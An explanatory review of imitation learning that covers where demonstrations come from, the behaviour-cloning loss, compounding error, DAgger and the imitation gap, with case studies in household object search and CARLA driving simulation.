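# What policies inherit from the source of their demonstrations: humans, scripts, search, self-play and other models

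## Demonstrations, where they come from, and how a policy copies them

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. One common way to get a policy is imitation learning, in which engineers collect recorded sequences of observations and actions, called demonstrations, and train a network to reproduce the actions. The person or program that produced the recordings is the demonstrator, and the trained policy is the student. Robots, self-driving cars, game-playing programs and chatbots all get some of their behaviour this way. The student can pick up the demonstrator's skill, but also habits that made sense only in the demonstrator's position.

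A robot has to find a chair in a house it has never entered. Its engineers generate the demonstrations with a planner, a program that computes a short route on a map that already shows the chair. The planner drives straight there, without stopping in a doorway to scan a room or trying a room and backing out again. The robot has a camera but no map, so it needs to do both, and the demonstrations contain no examples of either. *Racing the Clock* (Meher, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a policy trained on demonstrations from a planner given every target's location collected fewer objects than one trained on demonstrations from a planner that had to search.

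A language model is a policy too. Its observation is the text so far and its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), so a prompt with a good response serves as a demonstration.

### Where demonstrations come from

People are the oldest source. A human operator mostly tries to get the task done, without an explicit score, and the recordings cover whatever situations a competent person gets into. People also use senses that the policy copying them may lack. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024), for example, a fruit picker squeezes a fruit and leaves it on the branch if it feels hard, but the robot that copies the picker has only a camera. Human behavior also varies, and *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) lists pauses, noisy movements and several strategies for the same task as features that make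 human data harder to copy.

A script is a fixed routine, such as "move above the nut, lower the gripper, close it", that a programmer writes for one task. The programmer has already picked steps that work, so the script optimises nothing while it runs. Its recordings tend to cover only situations close to the intended path, with nearly the same action each time.

Planners minimise an explicit objective, such as path length, often using the simulator's full internal state. Their recordings mostly show efficient successes. Search programs, such as chess engines, try many sequences of moves before each choice and pick the move with the best evaluation. A recording of the game contains the chosen moves but usually none of the rejected lines, and a policy trained on it has to learn to choose those moves without searching. A self-play agent learns by playing with or against copies of itself, so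 it optimises its score with those partners or opponents, and its games may leave out things that human players commonly do.

The last type of source is another trained model, called a teacher model, and training a student on its outputs is called distillation. A teacher model produces what its own training reinforced, and the data cover the prompts somebody chose to send it.

### The behaviour-cloning loss

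The simplest way to copy a demonstrator is behaviour cloning: supervised training of the student to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Belkhale and colleagues give the standard form of the loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here D is the set of recorded pairs of situation s and action a, θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the student gives to action a in situation s. A pair adds about 0.11 to the sum if the student gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning is this training applied to an existing language model, with tokens as the actions.

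The formula has no term for whether the task succeeds, so a wasteful detour and a clever shortcut count the same if the demonstrator took them. The sum also runs only over situations in D, so the loss does not constrain the student in any other situation.

### Compounding error and DAgger

The second of those properties causes problems once the student acts by itself. A small mistake puts it in a situation slightly unlike those in the data, where it is more likely to make another mistake, and so on. Researchers call this compounding error.

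*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the classic bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose each step has a loss between 0 and 1, a task lasts T steps, and the student disagrees with the demonstrator with probability e in the situations the demonstrator visits. Then the student's expected total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most eT². With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100. If each mistake added a loss of 1 and had no further effect, the expected excess would be eT, which is 1.

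The figure of 100 needs some care, because it is also the most that any policy can lose over 100 steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes this limit by stating the bound as the smaller of T and eT². It also gives a simple model of where the square comes from. The first mistake falls on step t with probability e(1−e)^(t−1), and a student that never recovers loses 1 on each of the T−t+1 steps from there to the end. With T = 100 and e = 0.01, summing over t gives an expected loss of about 37, which is still far worse than 1.

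Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the student clones the recordings.
2. The student performs the task itself, mistakes included, while the system records every situation it reaches.
3. The demonstrator labels each of those situations with the action it would have taken there.
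4. The new labels join all the earlier data, the student trains again on the whole set, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The demonstrator thus ends up showing how to get out of the trouble that this particular student gets into. The guarantee for DAgger is an excess cost of about ueT plus a constant, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. A car that drifts towards the kerb has a small u. With u = 1 the main term is 1 for the numbers above. When one mistake ruins the whole run, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. (The e in this guarantee is also a different quantity, since it measures error in the situations that arise during DAgger's own training runs.)

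Two games in the same work give examples of situations missing from demonstrations. In a kart-racing game, a human expert steered around a track that floats in space. Extra laps of human driving did not reduce the clone's falls, because the laps were similar and contained few examples of recovering from a bad position. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the student no longer fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a near-optimal planner that could simulate the exact consequences of its actions. It always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so its clone had no example of what to do right next to one and often got stuck there.

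DAgger also adds data, but most of its gain in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) came from which situations were labeled. The task was for a robot arm to push clutter aside to free a target object. With 26,373 labels from situations the demonstrator had visited, the student succeeded in 66.7% of simulated test scenes. With the same number of labels from the same demonstrator, but in situations that students had visited, it succeeded in 87.8%. Increasing the data from the demonstrator's own situations to 111,555 labels raised success to only 78.8%, compared with 90.7% for DAgger at that size.

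How badly errors compound depends on the setting, and later work improves on the quadratic bound in some cases. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that cloning with the logarithmic loss above can keep total error growing only in proportion to T, if the demonstrator is deterministic and the student uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. Under those conditions, DAgger's guarantee does not generally scale better with T. For demonstrators that act partly at random, the paper shows that growth with the square of T can be unavoidable without something like a small u. Its main results also assume that the student's network can represent the demonstrator's policy, which matters below.

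Imitation can go much worse when actions are continuous, such as the exact angle of a joint. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which a smooth, deterministic student's error in use grows exponentially with the length of the task, relative to its error on the demonstrator's data. This happens even though the system damps out disturbances and the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic. They also proved that plain cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations spread out enough around the demonstrator's usual path.

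Language models have a version of this problem called exposure bias. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of distillation methods, describes how a model trained only on correct beginnings drifts once its own text departs from them. One remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher model supplies its own next-token probabilities at each position. This is close to DAgger, because the student's output determines which situations the teacher labels.

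### The imitation gap

Everything so far assumes that the student could act like the demonstrator if it had the right examples. The chair-finding robot can't, because its planner used privileged information, meaning facts that the student cannot observe. However many examples the robot gets, it still won't have the planner's map. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the term imitation gap for the resulting difference between demonstrator and student. The student can do worse as a result of copying actions that made sense only with the extra facts.

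A small example shows the mechanism. An agent stands before two doors. One pays 1 and the other costs 10, and which is which changes at random from episode to episode. The agent can open a door at once, or it can first pay 0.1 to look and find out. (Vuorio and colleagues use a version with payoffs ten times as large, in which the agent listens for a tiger.)

The demonstrator already knows which door is good. Opening it immediately earns 1, and looking first would earn 0.9, so the demonstrator never looks. In a large set of recordings, about half the episodes are "open left", about half are "open right", and none contain "look". The student cannot tell the episodes apart, so copying them means choosing a door at random, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5. A policy that looks first gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

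It is tempting to think that the student might discover looking by accident during training. The loss works against that. Any probability that the student gives to looking has to come from the two doors, which makes the recorded actions less likely:

| Chance that the student looks first | Behaviour-cloning loss | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | −4.5 |
| 10% | 0.80 | −3.96 |
| 50% | 1.39 | −1.8 |
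| 100% | infinite | 0.9 |

The table assumes that the student opens the good door after looking and otherwise picks at random. The lowest loss comes with the worst payoff. More demonstrations do not change this, because a million episodes have the same half-and-half split as a thousand.

Weihs and colleagues proved that if the student can represent any policy that depends only on its own observations, the best clone averages the demonstrator's action probabilities over all the true states that give the student the same observation. This averaging is harmless when the demonstrator would act the same way in all of those states. But if it would turn left in half of them and right in the other half, the clone picks left or right at random, which the demonstrator would never do.

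DAgger does not fix this. At the two doors, the demonstrator would always give the label "open left" or "open right". Weihs and colleagues tested a harder version with several doors. One safe door gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code. Of the others, one gives 2 and the rest give −2. The demonstrator goes straight to the door that gives 2. Methods that only imitated, including DAgger, scored −0.59 at best. Pure reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and reward, scored 0. A method that imitates only where the student can reproduce the demonstrator's choice, and learns from reward elsewhere, scored 1, the best possible result without knowing the hidden fact.

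The missing behaviour can be an ordinary action such as turning, rather than a separate "look" action. In *TunnelVision*, a small grid world from *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), the demonstrator sees all eight cells around it and walks to the goal without ever turning. The student sees only three cells in the direction it faces, so it has to keep turning to see and avoid obstacles.

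A student with memory can close some imitation gaps on its own, when the facts it lacks come to light while it does roughly what the demonstrator did. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which DAgger-style methods do well in such cases. The gap does harm when the student has to do something the demonstrator had no reason to do. Giving the demonstrator extra information can therefore both help and hurt the student. In *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), an analysis for language-model agents, extra information improves the demonstrator's performance, but the guarantee for the student also depends on how closely it can reproduce the demonstrator's actions. Its method uses a compromise demonstrator, whose actions stay close to those of an expert without the extra information.

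The same trade-off appears when language models are trained on mathematics. Robert and Qader review methods in which the teacher is the student model with the reference solution added to its prompt, so the teacher's only advantage is the extra information. One danger they describe is that the student comes to rely on information it will not have at test time.

### Coverage and consistency

Two properties of a data set, coverage and consistency, summarize much of this. Coverage is the range of situations that the demonstrations contain, including mistakes and recoveries. The kart and Mario clones failed because their demonstrations lacked coverage. Consistency is how similar the demonstrator's actions are in similar situations. A common measure is action entropy, which is zero if the demonstrator always does the same thing in a given situation and rises as its choices spread out. When entropy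 is high, the student needs many examples of each situation to learn what the demonstrator typically does there.

Choices based on privileged information look just like noise to a student that lacks it, even when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent. In the two-door example, the demonstrator's choice has zero entropy given the information it has, but the same data have the entropy of a fair coin flip given only what the student observes.

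Much earlier work on data collection tried to maximise coverage, but the easiest way to reach unusual situations is to have the demonstrator behave erratically, which adds erratic actions to the data for the policy to copy. Belkhale and colleagues separated the effect of coverage from that of erratic actions by using scripted demonstrators on two simulated tasks: steering a point around an obstacle, and fitting a square nut onto a peg with a robot arm. In one condition, they randomly disturbed the system's motion, so that the script was knocked off course and then demonstrated a clean correction. In the other, they added noise to the script's own actions. They matched the noise levels so that both conditions reached a similar spread of situations.

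The disturbances generally helped, up to a point. On the nut task, performance began to drop once they became large, probably because the data were then too thin in any one region. Noise in the actions did only moderate harm with plenty of demonstrations, since random errors average out. With few demonstrations (10 for the point task, 50 for the nut), policies trained with action noise did considerably worse than those trained with a comparable amount of disturbance. So the same spread of situations can help or hurt, depending on whether it comes from disturbances or from noise in the demonstrator's actions.

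Human demonstrations often cover a wider range of states than scripted ones, but their actions are less consistent. Belkhale and colleagues show this in the nut task. DAgger avoids much of this tradeoff because the student's own errors supply the coverage while the demonstrator's labels stay consistent. However, the demonstrator must be able to label unusual states on demand, which is easy for a planner and tiring for a person.

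### When a tendency belongs to the demonstrator

If a student is timid, reckless or bad at looking around, and its demonstrator was too, the student may have inherited the trait, but something else could also have caused it. To attribute the trait to the demonstrator, an experiment has to train at least two students on different demonstrators and keep everything else the same.

Architecture is one of the things to hold fixed when comparing sources of demonstrations, because a weakness in the student can be mistaken for a fault in the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues trained several kinds of student on the same demonstrator in one of their hard control problems. A standard network with a squared-error loss drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which builds each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time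 improved it further.

Comparisons between demonstrators also need equal amounts of data. For the clutter-pushing arm, about four times as many labels from the demonstrator's own runs added 12 percentage points. If the data sets differ in size, researchers could easily attribute a gain that large to a better demonstrator.

Students' starting skill is easy to overlook. Most students now begin as pretrained models with existing habits, which training can bring out whatever the demonstrations contain. Robert and Qader report that even a random training signal can raise mathematics scores in Qwen models, but not in Llama or OLMo models, and they attribute the effect to pretraining. The students being compared should therefore start from the same model, and it helps to measure the tendency being studied both before and after training. Runs should also be repeated, because two random seeds of the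 same model can differ by as much as fifteen points on a thirty-question mathematics competition.

Grislain and colleagues came close to the ideal in a small experiment that trained students to reach a goal in a 13 × 13 maze. When the student saw only a small patch around itself and the demonstrator could always see the goal, the student never learned to explore and fell short of the best achievable return. When both saw the whole maze, or both saw only the patch, the student quickly reached the maximum return for that view. The patch-only pair is the important control because it shows that a student with a limited view can learn to explore by cloning if its demonstrator had to explore too. In a similar grid-world experiment, Weihs and colleagues widened the demonstrator's view in steps. Students were much slower to find the goal even when the demonstrator saw only slightly further than they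 did, although the widest gaps were not always the worst.

Larger experiments rarely change only one thing. Meher and colleagues trained a student on each of their two planners, using the same architecture, scenes, number of records and training settings. This is a strong design, but one planner chose between individual objects and the other between rooms, and they also carried out their plans differently. Meher and colleagues therefore treat each planner as a complete scheme of supervision, and do not attribute the difference between the students to the hidden target locations alone.

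## Searching a house: human, shortest-path and exploration demonstrations

The chair-finding robot is doing a standard benchmark task called object-goal navigation. A simulated robot starts at a random spot in an unfamiliar house, receives the name of an object category such as "chair" or "plant", and has to find one. In the usual version, it can move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees, tilt its camera or stop. It succeeds only if it chooses to stop within a metre of a matching object within 500 steps, so a robot that walks up to a chair and continues past it without stopping fails.

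Researchers have trained policies for this task on recordings of people, of shortest paths and of exploration scripts, and they disagree about which is best. Experiments published in 2022 and 2023 found shortest paths nearly useless. Later in 2023, another group got better results from shortest paths than from exploration, but in 2024 a third group found that exploration worked better.

### How the demonstrations are made

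Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022) collected the human recordings for *Habitat-Web* by putting a house simulator in a web browser and paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to steer the robot with a keyboard. The workers saw the robot's camera view and an instruction such as "Find and go to chair". The software accepted a recording only if the worker reached the object, so the data contain no failed searches. It set no limit on steps, so they do contain long ones. Collecting 80,000 recordings took about 2,900 hours and cost $50,000.

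A shortest-path recording costs almost nothing to make because a program uses the simulator's map to find the route to the nearest matching object, then picks the actions that follow it. These recordings average 67 steps, compared with 243 for human recordings. The robot's camera captures about 33% of the house's floor area, compared with 68% in the human recordings.

Frontier exploration falls between human and shortest-path demonstrations. A script maps what the robot has seen and heads for a frontier, a boundary between the seen and unseen parts of the house. Once the goal object comes into view, the script takes the shortest path to it. The script has to search, as the student will, but it searches the same way for a bed as for a toilet, whereas a person looking for a bed would skip the kitchen.

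### Habits copied from human searchers

Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a fairly simple recurrent network on each kind of recording, roughly matching the number of steps. The network trained on 114,000 shortest paths succeeded in 4.4% of episodes in new houses, and the one trained on 35,000 human recordings succeeded in 31.6%. Training on 70,000 human recordings raised the success rate to 35.4%, still far below the 93.7% that people achieved. On a second task, carrying an object to a named place, training on human recordings again worked much better than training on shortest paths (17.5% against 1.7% in familiar houses with new object positions).

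They also watched samples of 300 validation episodes and measured how the students searched. The last column below describes an earlier agent trained with reinforcement learning, with rewards for exploring and for approaching the goal.

| Share of episodes with this behaviour | Student of shortest paths | Student of people | People | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peeking: returning to the last room after about 10 steps in a new one | 3.0% | 19.6% | 13.8% | 9.7% |
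| Turning left and right on the spot to look around | 0.0% | 4.3% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Seeing at least 75% of the house | 10.1% | 55.3% | 52.1% | 49.0% |
| Walking straight to the goal at the end | 0.0% | 10.3% | 23.6% | 0.1% |

Policies trained on human demonstrations also checked the corners of rooms for small objects and went back to recheck some areas, although there are no counts for these behaviors.

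Thorough search need not come from people, since the reinforcement-learning agent saw most of the house nearly as often. Looking around on the spot is more likely to be an inherited habit, because only people and their student did it. The peeking measure counts any quick return to the previous room, whether it was a deliberate glance or hesitation in a doorway, which may partly explain why the student "peeked" more than its demonstrators did. The comparison also used the best students, so the amounts of data may not match exactly.

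Some of the trained policies' faults have no obvious counterpart in the human demonstrations. The policies pushed against obstacles until they got stuck, circled several copies of the goal object until time ran out, or stopped just outside the required distance.

The human recordings were also not very consistent. When 20 people searched for a cabinet from the same starting point, they took different routes, often to different cabinets. A shortest-path program makes nearly the same choice every time, but the policy trained on its paths did far worse than the one trained on human recordings. Ramrakhya and colleagues concluded that a shortest path is "inimitable" because the task requires exploration, which a shortest path doesn't include.

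### Equal steps, then equal starting scores

That experiment left open whether people were special or whether any searching demonstrator would do. Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *PIRLNav*, added frontier exploration to the comparison. They used a newer set of scanned homes with six goal categories and gave each student about 12 million steps of demonstration. Success on validation houses was:

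- 6.4% after 240,000 shortest paths
- 44.9% after 70,000 exploration runs
- 64.1% after 77,000 human searches

They attributed the first figure to the imitation gap. The difference between the other two probably comes from what people know about houses, though people and the script also differ in other ways, such as how they move near furniture.

The second stage of *PIRLNav* is reinforcement learning, with a reward only for success. A policy trained from scratch almost never earns that reward, so it has nothing to learn from, whereas a clone already succeeds some of the time. But this type of reinforcement learning also needs a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow from a situation, and cloning does not produce one. An untrained critic's bad estimates quickly damage the cloned policy. A critic trained on the human recordings would predict success everywhere, because all of the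 recordings succeed.

Ramrakhya and colleagues therefore froze the clone, let it run, and trained the critic on the results for 8 million steps. They then gradually raised the policy's learning rate while lowering the critic's. With 20,000 human demonstrations, the clone had a success rate of 52.0%. Plain reinforcement learning raised that to 53.6%, and the full procedure to 61.9%. With all 77,000 demonstrations, the full procedure raised the success rate from 64.1% to 70.4%.

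A student that was already more successful would begin reinforcement learning with an advantage, so the comparison used a saved version of each student that succeeded in about 48% of a sample of training episodes. That was the shortest-path student's highest success rate, so the versions of the other two came from earlier in training. After reinforcement learning, success on validation houses was 43.6% for the student trained on shortest paths, 51.3% for the one trained on exploration and 66.1% for the one trained on human demonstrations.

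The comparison with shortest paths is less well controlled than it looks. The student trained on them scored 48% in its training houses and about 6% in new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training houses. Reinforcement learning then raised its training score much more than its validation score. The comparison between human and exploration demonstrations is more convincing, because the exploration student was slightly ahead of the human-trained student on validation houses before reinforcement learning and about 15 points behind it afterwards.

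More exploration data did not close the gap. Success stopped improving at around 70,000 runs, in data sets ranging from 10,000 to 150,000. Ramrakhya and colleagues suspect that the runs lack exploration suited to the goal. Collecting 150,000 runs in the same few houses may also add little new information. The human data went only up to 77,000 recordings, so success with human data may also level off if more are added.

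### Does picking the clone's failures inflate its gain?

*PIRLNav* also has a test on validation episodes chosen to disfavour the human data. The "shortest-path-favouring" set contains episodes in which the shortest-path clone succeeded and the human clone failed, plus episodes in which both failed. Together those are simply all the episodes that the human clone failed. The "exploration-favouring" set follows the same rule with the exploration clone, so it should contain the same episodes, and the human-trained policy does have identical scores on both:

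| Demonstrations | Clone | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 5.2% | 34.8% |
| Frontier exploration | 26.3% | 43.0% |
| People | 0.0% | 57.2% |

The rise from 0% to 57.2% exaggerates what reinforcement learning achieved. Suppose a clone had an even chance of success in every episode. It would fail about half of them, and if it retried those with no further training, it would succeed in about half. Its score would rise from 0% to about 50% because the first score covered only episodes it had failed by chance.

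Real episodes differ in difficulty, so the effect here is smaller, but there are signs that it is substantial. If these are the same policies that scored 64.1% and 70.4% over all validation episodes, the final policy must have succeeded in only about 78% of the episodes the clone had solved, even though it was better overall. Reinforcement learning may have damaged some abilities, but much of this loss is probably chance. Rerunning the unchanged clone on the episodes it failed would give the right baseline.

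The final scores are better evidence than the gain. Selecting cases where the human clone failed should, if anything, disadvantage the policy that started from that clone, yet it still finished 14 points ahead of the exploration policy and 22 points ahead of the shortest-path policy.

### Shortest paths in ten thousand houses

*SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) then succeeded in training students on shortest-path demonstrations. The students searched new houses, peeked into rooms and backtracked, although the demonstrations contained no searching. A program generated the homes' floor plans and furnished them. The student was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it trained on stretches of up to 100 past camera frames. SigLIP, a strong pretrained image encoder, turned each frame into features.

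In the main comparison, a policy trained on 100,000 shortest-path episodes succeeded 57.0% of the time, and one trained on an exploring demonstrator succeeded 46.5% of the time. With only 200 test episodes, that is a difference of 21 successes, or roughly twice the standard error, so the result is suggestive but not overwhelming. Success also fell to 43.5% when the shortest-path episodes came from 100 houses with 1,000 episodes each, instead of 10,000 houses with 10 each.

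One plausible explanation for how students learn to search from demonstrators that never searched is that the averaging described in the previous section does less harm in a house. When a student's observations don't show which doorway leads to the mug, it spreads its choices over the doorways. This worked very badly in the two-door example, where a wrong choice had serious consequences, but in a house a wrong doorway only adds some steps. The demonstrations also start at random places, including rooms without the goal, so they contain plenty of examples of leaving such a room. A student that has just entered a bedroom without the mug may act as if it had started there, and leave. Nobody has tested this account directly, and it does not explain why the earlier shortest-path students failed so badly.

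Part of the gain from more data may come from better object recognition rather than better searching. As the number of training episodes rose from 1,000 to 10,000 to 100,000, success rose from 19% to 39% to 57%, but the share of rooms visited hardly changed (48%, 53% and 52%). The student trained in 100 houses visited slightly more rooms than the one trained in 10,000. The share of rooms visited is an imperfect measure of searching, since a student that finds the object early has no reason to visit more rooms. When Ehsani and colleagues supplied perfect object detection to a version trained on several tasks, its success at finding objects rose from 55% to 85%.

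### Exploration ahead again

Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues (2024), in *HM3D-OVON*, returned to scanned homes, with 145 for training and 280 training categories instead of six. They borrowed much of the *SPOC* design, including SigLIP and a transformer with a 100-step memory, and compared shortest paths with frontier exploration under four training schemes. These are the success rates in new houses for familiar categories:

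| Training scheme | Shortest paths | Frontier exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.1% | 11.1% |
| DAgger | 13.4% | 18.1% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| DAgger, then reinforcement learning | 37.7% | 41.3% |

Yokoyama and colleagues describe the gains in the first, second and fourth schemes as 4.6 to 6.0 points, though the fourth scheme's gain is 3.6 in their own results. The third scheme produced no gain, which they attribute to clones too weak for reinforcement learning to build on. The results are averages over three training runs and vary little between runs, so the advantage, though small, is probably real.

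The source of demonstrations mattered less once a good reward was available. A policy trained without demonstrations, using a reward for getting closer to the goal, reached 39.2%, which is higher than the best policy trained on shortest-path demonstrations and only 2.1 points lower than the best one trained on exploration demonstrations.

Yokoyama and colleagues offered two reasons for the conflict with *SPOC*. First, the exploration scripts differ. Theirs counts an area as explored once the robot has seen it from within three metres. The *SPOC* script goes from room to room, and in each room it drives towards unseen objects until it has seen 75% of the objects there or found the goal. This takes more steps and may depend too much on how a house is furnished. Second, generated houses have smaller floor plans and fewer obstacles than scanned ones, so a student may need to explore less.

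The *SPOC* script has to know where unseen objects are to drive towards them, and Ehsani and colleagues say that it uses substantially more privileged information than frontier exploration. Its student therefore has an imitation gap too. Because the *SPOC* comparison is between two privileged demonstrators, we can learn little from it about demonstrators that search using only what they have seen.

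### What the ablations support

The ablations in *SPOC*, experiments that each change or remove one ingredient of the system, show large effects for three candidate explanations. These effects were all measured on shortest-path data, so none directly shows what reverses the ranking.

The visual encoder made the biggest difference, with 19.6% success at finding objects for an older encoder and 55.0% for SigLIP. Training the student on 100 frames at a time instead of 10 raised success from 34.0% to 55.0%. Both effects are larger than the gap between the two demonstrators. But the *HM3D-OVON* students had the same type of encoder and a 100-step memory, and those trained on shortest paths still did worse. A better encoder and a longer memory can therefore raise a shortest-path student's score, but they are not enough to put it ahead. In *HM3D-OVON*, replacing the transformer with a recurrent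 network barely changed the score for cloning exploration data (10.5% against 11.1%).

House diversity has more support, and *SPOC* suggests that a lack of it held back the shortest-path students in *PIRLNav*, whose data set had 120 homes in all. Yet the *SPOC* student trained on 100 houses scored 43.5%, while the shortest-path clones in *PIRLNav* and *HM3D-OVON* scored 6.4% and 5.1% with a similar number of houses. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the number of houses can hardly explain a gap that large. The complexity of the houses could explain more of it, but no ablation in *SPOC* or *HM3D-OVON* varies that.

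The type of exploration script is also untested as a cause, though it clearly affects how well the demonstrator performs. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) ran a frontier explorer with different rules for picking the next frontier. The explorer succeeded in 72.9% of episodes when it preferred large frontiers within a set range, and in 66.8% when it always took the nearest. The comparison did not involve a student.

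The script and the complexity of the houses are the most likely causes, mostly because the evidence against the others is stronger. Settling the question would require policies trained on demonstrations from shortest paths, frontier exploration and the object-by-object script, each in both generated and scanned houses.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly avoids shortest-path demonstrations but does not repeat the comparison. Meher and colleagues came closest in 2026 when they compared two planners, and the policy trained on the planner that had to search did better. *FOM-Nav* (2025) uses a compromise script, which at each step picks the frontier with the lowest average distance to the robot and the target. The script knows where the target is, but it moves only through places that the robot could have chosen to explore.

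*IntentNav* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses the *Habitat-Web* recordings but changes what the student copies. For each moment in a recording, software identifies the frontier the person went on to explore, and the student learns to pick that frontier on a map. A separate controller handles the movement. This student succeeded in 82.2% of test episodes, compared with 35.4% for one that predicted single movements from five recent camera frames. Much of the improvement came from the map, since choosing frontiers at random already gave 58.7%.

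The students' search habits also differed from people's. In the same set of houses, the share of revisits that uncovered nothing new was 0.48 for the student copying single movements, 0.19 for the frontier-picking student and 0.10 for people. For short out-and-back probes, the figures were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.07. So a student that copies one keypress at a time with little memory can wander in circles even if it learned from recordings of careful searchers.

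Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *StopWatch*, studied where policies trained on a frontier-exploration script fail. Their policy, built on a pretrained vision-language model, came within 25 cm of the goal in 76% of episodes with unfamiliar categories but succeeded in only 52%, and it often walked past the object. The demonstrations help explain this, because the script explores the same way whatever the goal is, so every step of the search is useful practice for a new category. Stopping requires recognising the goal, and each demonstration contains only one stop, always at a familiar kind of object.

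Liu and colleagues then trained the same model with a line of text before each action. The text correctly listed the objects in view and, if the goal was visible, its distance. Success rose to 89%. In a later test, after they removed episodes with labelling errors, a student given this text succeeded in 91.6% of episodes and the script itself in 96.1%, so the student had learned to search nearly as well as the script. When a separate model produced the text from camera images, success was 69.6%.

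That experiment had no shortest-path student, but its result affects how to interpret the earlier ones. Overall success depends on both searching for the object and recognising it and stopping. An exploration run gives a student far more practice at searching than a shortest path does, while both kinds of recording end in a single stop.

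## Driving in simulation: demonstrators that see more than the student

Copying a better-informed demonstrator is riskier in driving than in searching a house, because a car that misjudges a gap in traffic may crash, while a robot that picks the wrong doorway usually loses only time.

Most research on learning to drive from simulated demonstrations uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with towns, traffic, pedestrians and weather. Researchers usually let a program drive, record what the car's sensors pick up, and train a student on the recordings. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) names two popular sources of this data, Think2Drive, which is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and PDM-Lite, which is a set of hand-written rules. Both use privileged information from the simulator, while the student has only cameras and sometimes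 lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances.

### How PDM-Lite drives

*DriveLM* (2023) describes PDM-Lite's procedure, which in outline is:

1. Plan a path to the destination on a detailed map of the town.
2. Predict where every road user within 50 m will be over the next two seconds, assuming that each keeps its current steering, throttle and brake.
3. Propose a speed with a standard car-following formula, given the vehicles, pedestrians, red lights and stop signs on the path ahead.
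4. Simulate the car at that speed for two seconds and check whether its outline would overlap another vehicle's.
5. If it would, set the target speed to zero. Otherwise, drive at the proposed speed.

PDM-Lite also receives the type and settings of each staged hazard in advance, as Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaRL*.

It aims for 72% of the speed limit and averaged 12.5 km/h in tests by Jaeger and colleagues, but its safety margins are thin. Beyond a fixed minimum distance, the formula adds a gap of only 0.25 seconds to the vehicle ahead, or about 3.5 m at 50 km/h. Human drivers often learn to leave two seconds, or about 28 m.

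PDM-Lite can drive safely with thin margins because its measurements are exact. Suppose it is about to turn left across the path of a car approaching at 50 km/h, and needs 1.5 seconds to clear that car's lane. If the car is 25 m away, it will arrive in 1.8 seconds and PDM-Lite can go. If the car is 18 m away, it will arrive in 1.3 seconds and PDM-Lite has to brake. A student whose distance estimates can be wrong by 7 m cannot reliably tell these cases apart, so it should wait in both, since a wrong guess could cause a crash. But as in the two-door problem, the demonstrator has information the student lacks. PDM-Lite always has the exact distance, so its recordings contain no examples of waiting out of uncertainty.

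### The driving score

CARLA's main measure, the driving score, is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that finishes its route but commits each of these infractions once scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

Because the penalties multiply, scores depend heavily on route length. The Bench2Drive benchmark has 220 routes of about 150 m with one staged hazard each. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, with 5 to 21 hazards each. A policy that hit a vehicle at 10% of hazards and otherwise drove perfectly would have an expected score of 96 on a route with one hazard and 54 on a route with 15. Halving its collision rate would add 2 points on the short route and 20 on the long one.

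A policy can also score higher by abandoning a route. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) raised one policy's score from 0.96 to 5.10 on routes averaging 12 km by making it stop early to avoid further penalties.

### Braking for hidden pedestrians

Zimmerlin and colleagues also found that a demonstrator's caution can make its student less safe. By default, PDM-Lite slows down for a pedestrian about to enter the road, even one still hidden behind a parked car. Zimmerlin's team adjusted the car-following formula so that PDM-Lite braked later and harder, stopping about 4 m from a pedestrian who was by then easier to see. Students trained on the new recordings hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, while PDM-Lite's own rate of hitting them did not change.

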